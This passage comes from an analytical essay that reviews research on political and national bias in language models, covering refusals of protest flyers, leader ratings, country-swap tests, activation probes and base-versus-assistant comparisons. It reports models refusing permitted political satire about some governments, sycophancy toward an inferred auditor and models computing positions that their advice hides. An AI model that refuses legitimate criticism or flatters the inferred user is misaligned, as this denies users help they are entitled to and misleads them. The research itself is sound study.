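Whether a model looks hostile to a particular government also depends on which other governments are included in the comparison. Grok 4 Fast answered favourably about American authorities in only 3% of 31 usable answers. It seems to answer unfavourably about almost any government, since its rate was 2% for China and Chile and 0% for Turkey and Thailand. A comparison with Taiwan alone, at 49%, would make it look hostile to the country where its developer is based. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 answered favourably about China in all 60 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56, the reverse of what one would expect if training made models hostile to their own society.

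One smaller result does fit the headline. Grok refused 89% of requests for violent material about restrictive jurisdictions but only 61% of those about permissive ones. No other model had a meaningful gap of this kind.

### Four explanations for the refusals

Hostility to the West explains the results poorly. It should have produced harsher verdicts on Western governments, but the verdicts on support were milder for them. It should also have led to different treatment of the United States and Britain than of Chile and Japan. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all ten flyers against Trump and King Charles and seven of ten against the Chilean and Japanese leaders, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The data are enough to reject general hostility as the main cause of the 14% and 34%. They can't rule out a difference in tone, because the Oversight Board recorded whether a flyer was critical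 but not how harsh it was.

Legal caution is a better explanation. Most of the companies in the study tell their users to obey local law, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings nearly always mentioned laws against insulting royalty. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for flyers against Cambodia's king, who is largely ceremonial, so it wasn't simply protecting powerful autocrats. But both it and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdogan, even though Turkey enforces its laws against criticising the authorities. Legal caution also can't explain the results for Taiwan, which fit better with a broader caution about disputed subjects.

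The choice of jurisdictions makes this explanation hard to test further. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rated all five restrictive places "not free" and all five permissive ones "free". A reaction to the law would therefore look the same as a reaction to authoritarian government. Adding a free country that still prosecutes people for insulting its head of state would separate the two.

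Concern for the user's safety explains the data about as well. The flyer request began with "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the place, so a model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyers there, which in Bangkok could lead to prison. Refusals were generally more common for flyers than for limericks, as expected if the danger of public protest mattered. The Board worries that a demonstrator in Brisbane would get less help criticising China or Saudi Arabia, but none of its prompts put the protest in Brisbane. Moving the protest there would be a simple test. If the refusals disappeared, concern for safety would be the better explanation, and if they stayed, naming the country would be enough to trigger them.

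The remaining possible explanation is training text shaped by censorship. If such text had made the models friendlier to governments that censor, the models' verdicts on those governments should have been kinder too, but there is little sign of that apart from DeepSeek's answers about China. A model could still learn from such text to avoid a subject without learning to approve of the government. The requests were also all in English, and answers can differ by language. AP reports a separate study in which ChatGPT denied in English that China is generally considered a democracy but answered in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The Oversight Board data can't rule out this explanation, which could apply alongside legal caution and concern for safety.

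### Ratings of home leaders

Asking for a rating avoids some of these problems, because the model doesn't have to write a flyer that could get someone arrested. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They collected answers in a fixed window, from 3 to 5 March 2025, which left them with unequal samples: 10,000 for the French model Mistral, 5,000 for GPT-4o, 3,000 for Grok and 1,200 for DeepSeek.

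All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively overall. They rated Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi negatively, except that DeepSeek rated Xi positively. DeepSeek therefore showed some favouritism towards its home leader, but it still consistently rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the places and countries in the survey. Mistral showed no favouritism, since it rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Every model, including DeepSeek, rated Russia and China lowest.

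The American results are a problem for any test that uses a leader to stand for a society. GPT-4o and Grok rated one American president positively and another negatively, and party politics is a simpler explanation for this than hostility to America. An evaluator who measured that hostility by the rating of the current president would have found none in early January 2025 and a good deal by the end of the month, even though the model hadn't changed. It is safer to rate several figures from different parties, or the country itself.

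DeepSeek and GPT-4o also rated most leaders and places differently depending on whether the question was in English, simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) or traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China rose when the question was in Chinese. Chang and colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek wrote before rating Xi. It included reminders to be extremely careful and to avoid commenting on domestic policies, and the reply expressed resolute support for his leadership. Such a rating may reflect a rule about what to write as much as a learned view of Xi.

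To see whether ratings affect anything else, the researchers assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek a level of favourability towards each leader and asked how far they agreed with false statements about him. Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods, such as Putin riding bears, when the assigned view was more favourable. GPT-4o's agreement with damaging falsehoods changed much less, and DeepSeek's hardly changed for those about Xi or Macron. Restrictions on attacking people could have weakened the effect for damaging falsehoods, so an audit that counts only a model's false accusations may miss a bias that would show in its false praise.

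### Swapping the countries in a conflict

Ratings of real leaders can simply reflect what those leaders have done. The country-swap test by Abboud and colleagues avoids this problem by using 61 invented scenarios, written with help from specialists in international law. For each one, a model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. The study covered seven models that anyone can download and 32 pairs of countries, for a total of 5,600 pairs of prompts.

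A model's index is its average score for unequal treatment, on a scale from 0 to 15. The table gives the index for countries in conflict or tension and for the control pairs (invented countries and peaceful neighbours). It also gives the index for countries in conflict or tension recalculated without refusals and then without rejected premises.

| Model and region | Rival countries | Controls | Rivals, no refusals | Rivals, no rejected premises |
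|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, US | 2.87 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B, US | 2.95 | 2.45 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Europe | 3.78 | 2.90 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 3.79 | 3.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, US | 4.53 | 3.75 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 3.56 | 3.27 |

Every model treated rival countries less evenly than the controls. In a sample of the rival pairs, the index was 3.78 when the countries swapped roles and 2.54 when the researchers changed only the opening line of the prompt. About two-thirds of the apparent inequality in that sample was therefore ordinary variation between two long replies, rather than different treatment of the countries.

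For the two Qwen models, engagement explains most of what is left. Qwen3.5-122B disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of rival pairs. Dropping every pair with a disputed scenario cuts its index from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its control score. (The recalculated index covers a different set of prompts, so the comparison with the controls is rough.)

Abboud and colleagues suspect that accuracy partly explains the unequal treatment. If one country invading another fits what the model has learned, and the reverse does not, the model may analyse the first scenario and correct the second. An instruction to treat the stated facts as true lowered the index of Qwen3.5-122B by 1.08. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, which the training data cover, raised the index of Qwen3.5-397B by 1.19. Under this explanation, the user still gets unequal treatment, but the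 remedy would be to train the model to accept hypotheticals rather than to change its view of either country.

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest index, partly because it refused 21.1% of the rival prompts outright and usually refused both versions. It refused one version but not the other in only 3.8% of pairs.

For China and the United States, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 154 pairs as favouring the United States, 48 as favouring China and 64 as favouring neither. This is weaker evidence against hostility to America than these counts suggest, because the lean depends on the names being visible. In a smaller sample, 79% of the China–United States pairs with a clear direction favoured the United States when the judge was shown the names, but only 54% did when placeholders hid them. For Russia and Ukraine, the share favouring Ukraine fell much less, from 82% to 72%. The researchers can't tell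 whether the judge was biased towards America or whether hiding the names removed information it was using legitimately.

These counts also combine all seven models, three of them Chinese, so they don't show how the American-built models treated the United States. Testing for hostility to a model's own society would require counting the directions separately for each model.

### Writing about American and Chinese issues

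In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separate their results by the developer's country. They grouped 13,374 news articles into topics and chose 60 issues, 30 about China from American media and 30 about the United States from Chinese media. Two American and two Chinese models wrote letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about each issue. Each model received the same 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals in a separate category.

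Subtracting the percentage of texts mostly or only against an issue from the percentage mostly or only for it gives a net score:

| Model | US issues, in English | China issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | −22.2 | +19.0 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | −27.8 | +8.0 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −18.0 | −13.6 | +23.2 |
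| Qwen 3 | −5.8 | −14.3 | −16.1 | +28.2 |

In English, the two American models wrote far more favourably about American issues than about Chinese ones. Refusals can't explain this gap, because these models refused at most 1.5% of the English prompts. Even if all the refused prompts would have produced texts with the same stance, no score would have moved by more than 1.5 points.

The two sets of issues are not equivalent, though. American media supplied subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Chinese cyber-espionage, on which a favourable text would be strange. Some of the "American" issues, such as the role of giant pandas in diplomacy, are barely about America. It is safer to compare models on the same issues. Each group of models wrote more favourably about its developers' country than the other group did. In English, the American models scored on average 13 points higher than the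 Chinese models on the American issues and about 9 points lower on the Chinese ones. With Chinese prompts, the differences grew to about 28 and 24 points.

The prompt's language had a slightly larger overall effect than the developer's country, especially on Chinese issues. Every model wrote more favourably about China when prompted in Chinese. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts make models less favourable to the United States, but their totals support that only for the two Chinese models, while the American models became more favourable. All four models are now old, and GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time, so it would be worth running the same benchmark on current models.

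### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested whether a model's country of origin affects how it describes people. The published version covers 19 models and 3,991 political figures born after 1850, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. The researchers asked each model to describe a person, using a prompt that didn't mention politics or ask for a verdict. They then had the same model rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the description portrayed the person. They did this in the six official UN languages.

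To infer each model's ideology from its ratings of people, the study tagged each person using a scheme that political scientists apply to party manifestos, with tags such as human rights or market regulation. As described earlier, Western models favoured human rights and non-Western ones favoured economic control. The Chinese models were also harsher on people the Chinese government regards as dissidents, and models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured free-market figures.

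Models from the same country also differed. Among US models, Google's Gemini leaned towards progressive values and environmentalism, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Some apparent national differences in a comparison of two or three models could therefore come from the policies of particular companies. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a low score could come from a harsher description or a stricter rating.

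Buyl and colleagues measured the values expressed in these portraits, but those values don't establish how a model treats its own country. A portrait that praises Martin Luther King's work for civil rights counts as support for human rights, but it also implies that the United States was denying those rights. A Western model can therefore score highly on Western values by praising people who opposed Western governments.

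### Western values and criticism of the West

The same values appear in personal advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas about subjects such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and disagreement with a manager. The prompts indicated which of ten countries the user was from, some by their language and some by a sentence such as "I am from India". No model refused a prompt, and two LLM judges scored all 840 replies on a scale from 1 (collectivist, putting family or group first) to 5 (individualist).

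The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the answers people in the same countries gave to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and on questions about marriage and women's careers. The models' advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey answers. Japan was the only country whose users got more collectivist advice than the survey would predict, perhaps because the models relied on an outdated stereotype.

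The exact size of the gap is uncertain because a 3 for a piece of advice may not mean the same as a 3 for a survey answer about divorce, and the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.58. A model that gave every user identical advice would also have its largest gap in the most collectivist country. But the models adjusted their advice to the user's stated country, and it still leaned the same way in nearly every country.

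Models with Western values can readily write attacks on Western leaders because those values include the freedom to mock a president. Someone who believes in that freedom can prefer the American system to the Chinese one and still help with a flyer against Trump. In the Oversight Board study, Llama 4 Maverick recommended supporting the American and British governments, but it also wrote every flyer against Trump and King Charles and answered that there were good reasons to protest in all five permissive jurisdictions.

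Holding a country to its own stated standards has a similar effect. A model that has learned to favour press freedom will tend to describe countries that protect it favourably, but its output will be critical when one of their governments jails a reporter. Open societies also publish more about their own failings in newspapers, court judgments and official inquiries, which gives the model more detailed material for a critical essay. Either mechanism can produce criticism without hostility to the country.

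A difference in hostility would show in how the model judges the same act by two governments. Suppose each government jails a reporter without trial, and the model condemns both equally, with a score of −2. It may still write a satirical poem about its own country's leader in 95 of 100 attempts and about the other country's leader in only 60. That is a large gap in willingness, and it disadvantages people who want to criticise the other government. If the model instead scored its own country −2 and the other −1, it would be harsher on its own country, even if it never refused to write a poem about either leader.

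The American models' texts on American issues are evidence against hostility of that kind. But they don't overturn the result of GPT-4o's forced choices, in which American lives came last. A model can write favourably about a country's policies and still rank its people last when asked a different sort of question.

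## Looking for political stance inside the model

Bounds show how far a model's missing answers could change a result, but not what those answers would have been. The model's internal calculations are another source of evidence, because a model may compute something like a verdict even when it doesn't give one.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) found that two models withheld a verdict about equally often but differed widely in how often they took a strong position when forced to choose. In one part of the study, a user leaned towards one side of a public policy question and wanted help thinking it through. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. When the researchers made them pick a side, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

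Debevc and colleagues mention that models might encode sensitive content without expressing it. They say this needs checking, and their own first screening found no sign of it. Researchers have also studied the answers that refusals hide in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can examine the internals of Muse or Llama, but not of Claude or ChatGPT.

### From activations to a probe

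A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called activations, using information from earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, used in several studies below, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

A linear probe can predict a property of the text from these numbers. To build one for political leaning, an evaluator would:

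1. Collect contrasting texts, such as 500 left-wing and 500 right-wing statements on the same topics, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations *h* at one layer, usually at the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole text.
3. Fit a logistic classifier, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). It multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the total into a probability.
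4. Test the probe on topics that were absent from the training texts.

A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the text is right-wing, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. The weights *w* also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises this probability. Amayuelas and colleagues used the same kind of classifier on embeddings of finished passages, while these probes use the activations of the model being studied.

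### What probes have found

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three small models begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and trained probes to predict a score based on the politician's voting record from that output. For politicians left out of the training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15.

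The prompts contained little besides a name, so the models might have memorised each politician's record. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes to prompts about 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. This shows that the probes capture something broader than voting records, although the training data probably also described the slant of outlets such as Fox News.

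In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a probe on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how often each probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one. The rate was close to chance (50%) in the first layers, passed 92% at layer 14 and reached 93.5% at layer 18. When Tam asked the model to name the party of a tweet's author, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets, such as holiday greetings, contain no partisan signal, so the gap isn't evidence of concealment.

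A single left–right axis can mix unrelated ideas. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits it into four axes: equality versus markets, global versus national, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. GPT-4o wrote opposing comments on 970 news headlines, giving about 10,000 statements. Logistic probes on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters classified unseen statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%.

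On statements from other sources, separate probes for values such as economic equality and state authority stayed accurate, while a single left–right probe got worse. At layer 8 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the directions for equality and authority had a correlation of 0.85, although the researchers class equality as left-wing and authority as right-wing. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. The probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o imitates each political side, because GPT-4o wrote the training statements. The researchers also ended each test text with "The leaning is", which prompts the model to label the text.

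The global–national probes come closest to the subject of hostility and were right 96% to 99% of the time, but they detect an ordinary political lean rather than hostility.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages. Larger models gave more left-libertarian answers, and English prompts produced some of the most left-libertarian results. The researchers probed only one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, and only in English, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. A probe on the model's best attention head separated the two groups of texts with 90% accuracy.

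### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about political leaning, but the model might never use that information. To check, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. They then score the stance of the output. If the stance moves with α, the later layers respond to the direction, which a correlation alone can't establish.

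Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues, using pushes of different strengths. The correlation between the strength of the push and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Tam pushed Llama 3.1 at layer 18 while it completed sentences. After "Medicare for All would", a leftward push produced praise for universal coverage and a rightward push produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". But after "Repealing Obamacare would", both pushes produced arguments against repeal. Some completions also included invented quotations from real politicians.

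In one of Tam's examples, Llama was asked what the American Dream means today. When steered to the left, it described a book about how the ideal had served to justify brutality towards people of colour. When steered to the right, it described a podcast about liberty. Llama's partisan direction therefore includes attitudes to America, but the example doesn't show which attitude the model tends to express without steering.

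Steering a model towards a political stance can also stop it from answering properly. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama towards liberal answers in Turkish, the average number of irrelevant or refused answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 at one setting. Part of an apparent change in stance could then come from a change in which prompts still get a proper answer.

Pradhan and colleagues used stronger controls. They pushed three open-weight models away from the side each had picked in a forced choice, while a user asked for help thinking a question through. On a scale from −4 to +4, where positive scores mean the reply favoured the side the model had picked, Qwen's average went from +1.29 to −1.76. A random push of the same size had little effect, so the change didn't come from being pushed alone. Muse, which had the weakest probe, barely changed its stance. About half of Ministral's replies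 were garbled at full strength, but at half strength 96% were usable and the stance still shifted in the same direction.

Deleting the direction left the replies unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the models also store the same information elsewhere. The result also means that the models don't necessarily depend on the direction, even though pushing them along it can change their stance. The effect of the push also varied with the task. When the user asked for an argument for one side, the models kept arguing that side despite the push.

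### Representing a view and holding one

Any competent model needs to tell praise of America from contempt for it in order to summarise a hostile pamphlet, continue a patriotic speech or write both essays in a matched pair. Finding a direction inside the model that separates the two therefore does not show that the model holds contempt for America. The better a model can represent both sides, the more accurate a probe for this distinction should be.

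In an essay from the study by Kim and colleagues, for example, Mistral set out the case for immigration and then the case against it. The probe's score was liberal during the supporting arguments and conservative during the opposing ones. The score followed the view Mistral was describing at each point, so an average over the essay would mostly depend on how much space each side got.

The prompt can reverse which political side the activations associate with "good". In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then placed 9,493 common words on two axes, one from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. Words nearer to "liberal" were nearer to "good" under the liberal instruction (correlation 0.75), and words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" under the conservative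 one (0.79). With no instruction the correlation was 0.02, which is mild evidence that this model doesn't favour either side by default.

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without giving the model a political role. When the model adopted a political role, the same probes gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements. A probe result therefore applies to the model under a particular prompt, and evaluators should test the model with the prompt that users normally get.

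The probe's zero point is also an unreliable mark of neutrality. In *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), the same partisan probe scored Llama's activations on 84 prompts, on topics from abortion to cooking a steak. The average score was 0.169, further to the right than the average Republican tweet (0.080), even though the written replies were balanced. Tam traced about two-thirds of that score to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Part of the rest came from a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republican tweets.

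*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses activations to predict people's political preferences, but for reasons like these, it warns that its findings don't imply that models hold political beliefs.

Labelling the training texts by the model's own choices, rather than by the side each text supports, comes closer to measuring a view the model holds. Pradhan and colleagues had each model choose a side six times per question, then labelled each request by whether the user's side matched the model's usual choice. The same request could therefore get opposite labels for two models, and recognising a left-wing statement would not be enough to predict the label.

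On public policy, Ministral's written advice almost always took the user's side, but the probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers kept all versions of a question together in either the training data or the test data. Probes trained on four subject areas also worked on the fifth. This is good evidence that a model can compute agreement or disagreement that its advice doesn't show.

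Pradhan and colleagues define a position as forced-choice behaviour, not belief, and say that the probe may partly detect a general assistant persona. A test of hostility, whether it uses a probe or forced choices, should go further and establish that the model judges its own society more harshly across different wordings and that this judgement affects its ordinary output. A probe can provide evidence that the judgement persists across wordings, but showing that it affects output requires a causal check and behavioural tests.

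### What else a probe might detect

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred texts can fit almost any labels. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes for politically sensitive content can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on shuffled labels. When the researchers held out a whole category of political content for testing, the probes trained on correct labels kept 91% to 100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance. Testing on held-out topics is therefore essential, and so is balancing the labels within each topic. If most of the blame in the training texts concerns war and most of the praise concerns food, the probe may learn to recognise war rather than blame.

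Sentiment is harder to remove because blame is usually negative. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. A probe for blame might therefore give a high score to "The earthquake killed 3,000 people", which blames nobody. The training set should include sad statements without blame, cheerful ones without praise, and praise that uses negative words, such as "The country ended a brutal system of forced labour." The evaluator can then check whether the probe separates blame from misfortune.

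Using real people's names causes problems for probes, as it does for ratings of leaders, because the probe may detect a politician's party or reputation instead of political stance. The training statements should refer to "the government" or "the courts" rather than to named people, and the test can use invented officials.

A model's activations may differ simply because it is about to decline a prompt. *How Alignment Routes* summarises an earlier study of four models that responded very differently to sensitive Chinese political questions. Qwen2.5 mostly produced propaganda, while GLM-4 mostly gave accurate answers. In all four, probes detected politically sensitive content with at least 93.8% accuracy, so high probe accuracy on such content doesn't show what the model will write. A probe for blame could also learn to detect sensitivity instead. To prevent this, the evaluator can train the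 probe on equally sensitive statements of praise and blame, and compare declined prompts only with other declined prompts.

The country's name is another confound. If most of the blame examples used to train a probe concerned the United States, the probe could succeed by detecting the country rather than blame. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a linear classifier identified which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from with a score of 53.2%, where chance is 4.5%.

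### A probe for hostility

No published study appears to have trained a probe on praise and blame of countries and used it to compare a model's own society with others. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the political preferences of models from different countries as future work. The following design would test an American-built model, with France as the main comparison country.

The evaluator first chooses about 20 countries other than the United States and France, and writes matched statements for each, such as "Brazil's courts treated the protesters fairly" and "Brazil's courts treated the protesters unfairly". Each country appears as often in praise as in blame, so the probe can't use a country's name to predict the label. The probe learns to score blame higher than praise.

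The evaluator then tests the probe on matched statements about the United States and France. The probe should separate praise from blame equally well for both, since unequal error rates could create a gap between the two countries' scores on other texts.

The main test uses neutral text, such as descriptions of each country's railways, rivers and postal service. Let *z* = *w*·*h* + *b* be the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability. The gap is

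*B* = mean *z*(United States) − mean *z*(France),

and a positive value means that the activations for the American texts lie closer to blame. The gap doesn't depend on the probe's zero point, because *b* cancels out.

A gap between two countries means little without knowing how much countries usually differ. Suppose, hypothetically, that *B* is 0.3, but replacing the United States with each third country in turn gives gaps from −0.5 to +0.6. The American result is then unremarkable. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should retrain the probe each time without the country under test.

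*The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models represent countries, found that three models given no country behaved as if they had been given the United States. Naming the United States also changed their activations less than naming any other country did. Text that names no country is therefore a poor neutral baseline. Any gap between the United States and other countries could also reflect America's status as the default, so the evaluator should check whether other English-speaking countries show the same pattern.

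As a further control, the evaluator randomly swaps the praise and blame labels within the training pairs, refits the probe and recalculates *B*, perhaps 200 times. Activations differ between countries, so even a meaningless direction will produce some gap. The real gap should be larger than nearly all of those from shuffled labels.

Even a large gap on neutral text could reflect the model's prediction of what comes next. If many articles about American railways go on to complain about them, the activations may reflect a predicted complaint rather than any judgement by the model. The evaluator therefore needs a second probe, based on the design by Pradhan and colleagues. This probe is trained on statements about a third country, each labelled by whether it matches the model's own forced choice. The evaluator then applies it to descriptions of identical invented acts by the United States and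 France, such as jailing a reporter without trial.

This agreement probe is the better choice for prompts the model declines. The evaluator records activations just before the reply begins and uses only matched pairs in which the model declines both versions. The model will refuse some prompts on one attempt and answer them on another, so the evaluator can check the probe's scores against those answers. Without this check, the evaluator has no evidence that a probe trained on answered prompts still works on declined ones.

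For the causal check, the evaluator shifts the model's activations along the agreement direction, measures how the written verdicts on each country change, and repeats this with shifts of the same size in random directions. The evaluator also counts refusals and garbled replies at every shift size.

| Test | Result that would support hostility | Result that would support caution or another explanation |
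|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | The United States scores closer to blame than nearly all other countries, including other English-speaking ones | The American gap lies within the usual range, or shuffled labels produce gaps as large |
| Identical invented acts | The agreement probe shows more agreement with blame of the United States | It shows equal agreement for both countries |
| Prompts the model declines for both countries | The same difference appears | There is no difference, although the model declines more often for one country overall |
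| Causal check | A push that closes the internal gap also evens out the written verdicts | The push works no better than a random one, or mainly changes how often the model refuses |

The case for hostility would be strongest if the agreement probe showed a gap on identical acts and the same gap on declined prompts, and the model also wrote harsher verdicts on the United States in ordinary use. If the model declined American prompts more often but the probe worked well and showed no difference, caution would be the better explanation. If the probe was inaccurate on declined prompts, finding no difference would show very little.

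## Finding out whether training is the cause

Behavioural tests and probes of a finished model can show that it leans one way, but the lean could come from the text it learned from, the people who rated its replies, a rule its developer wrote or an instruction that a business customer added after training.

In an output audit, agreement with the user can also look like a political lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models gave left-leaning answers to three sets of political questions when the prompt didn't identify the asker. When the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. There are two possible explanations, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The models may answer an unidentified asker as if that person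 were on the left, in which case part of the measured lean is agreement with an imagined user. Or answers that already lean left may have little room to move further.

### What each cause predicts

Researchers separate the possible causes by checking when a lean appears and whether it affects the positions a model takes or only how often the model answers.

| Possible cause | When the lean should appear | What should change | How to isolate it |
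|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Already in the base model, and in models from different companies that use similar text | Mainly stance | Continue pre-training on chosen text |
| Instruction-tuning examples | Early in post-training | Stance or refusals, depending on the examples | Train one base model on different sets of examples |
| Human raters and reward models | During preference training | Stance, and refusals if raters reward them | Score matched statements with the reward model |
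| A developer's written rules | In one company's models, on the topics the rules cover | Mainly refusals and balanced answers | Compare versions trained with and without the rule |
| Instructions added at deployment | As soon as someone adds them | Either | Run the same weights without the instructions |

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model, so they often compare releases instead. This is weaker evidence, because a new release usually changes several things at once. The shift on abortion from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 could have come from any of the causes listed in the table.

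### Comparing a base model with its assistant

The most direct test is to compare a model's outputs before and after post-training. But a base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question about taxes, it may produce another question, as if continuing a questionnaire. It also rarely refuses, so a rise in refusals after post-training may partly reflect the model learning to treat the text as a request.

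One solution is to give both versions the same unfinished sentence, such as "The American courts are", and score what they add. Another is to put example questions and answers in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used this method because the Llama and OLMo base models gave no yes-or-no answers when asked directly. With this method, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the lean on several, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

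A third solution is to read the probabilities of the answer letters. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of base and post-trained models from American, French and Chinese developers. They wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft, and asked which country acted more justifiably and which less. A consistent preference should reverse the answer between the two questions, so the main analysis kept only the 31 scenarios where this usually happened. The score is

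log P(A) − log P(B),

averaged over both orders of the countries. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country, and +3 about 20 to 1.

In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China, which is close to neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training also moved two of the other three Chinese models towards China, and all three Western models away from it, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction their developer's nationality would suggest. That count could easily be chance (*p* = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives *p* = 0.032.

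Qwen's outputs also favoured a fictional country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured another called Bretherland, so knowledge of China's actual conduct can't fully explain the preference.

This method works only if the model was likely to answer with one of the two letters. For the base version of the French model Mistral, the two letters together had 0.04% of the probability, so its score means little. The post-trained version of another Chinese model, Yi, often began its answers with a bracket. When Bladon and Bent supplied the bracket, the apparent direction of Yi's shift reversed, making it the only model that shifted against its developer's side.

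There are two more reasons for caution. A base model may have a preference that the question fails to bring out, in which case post-training could have revealed the preference rather than created it. Qwen's preference also shrank when it could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. Its score fell to +0.84, and it chose the letter favouring China and the letter favouring the other country almost equally often.

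The post-trained Mistral scored −1.46 on France in English, which looks like hostility to its own society, but +0.45 in French. The negative score is unreliable because the letters had only 9% of the probability in English. The positive score isn't unusual. Bladon and Bent's table gives five other post-trained models positive scores for France in French, including +0.57 for Google's Gemma, although they describe Mistral's as the only one.

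The other result partly supports the critics. The three Western models disfavoured China most when its opponent was a country such as Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when it was the United States. This suggests that they favour the United States less than those countries, which would match GPT-4o's exchange rates. But the breakdown covers only the post-trained models, so it doesn't show that post-training is the cause.

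### The politics of the training text

Most developers keep their training data secret, but the OLMo family of models has published data and saved copies from several stages of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled OLMo's training data and the pre-training text of two other models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

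| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
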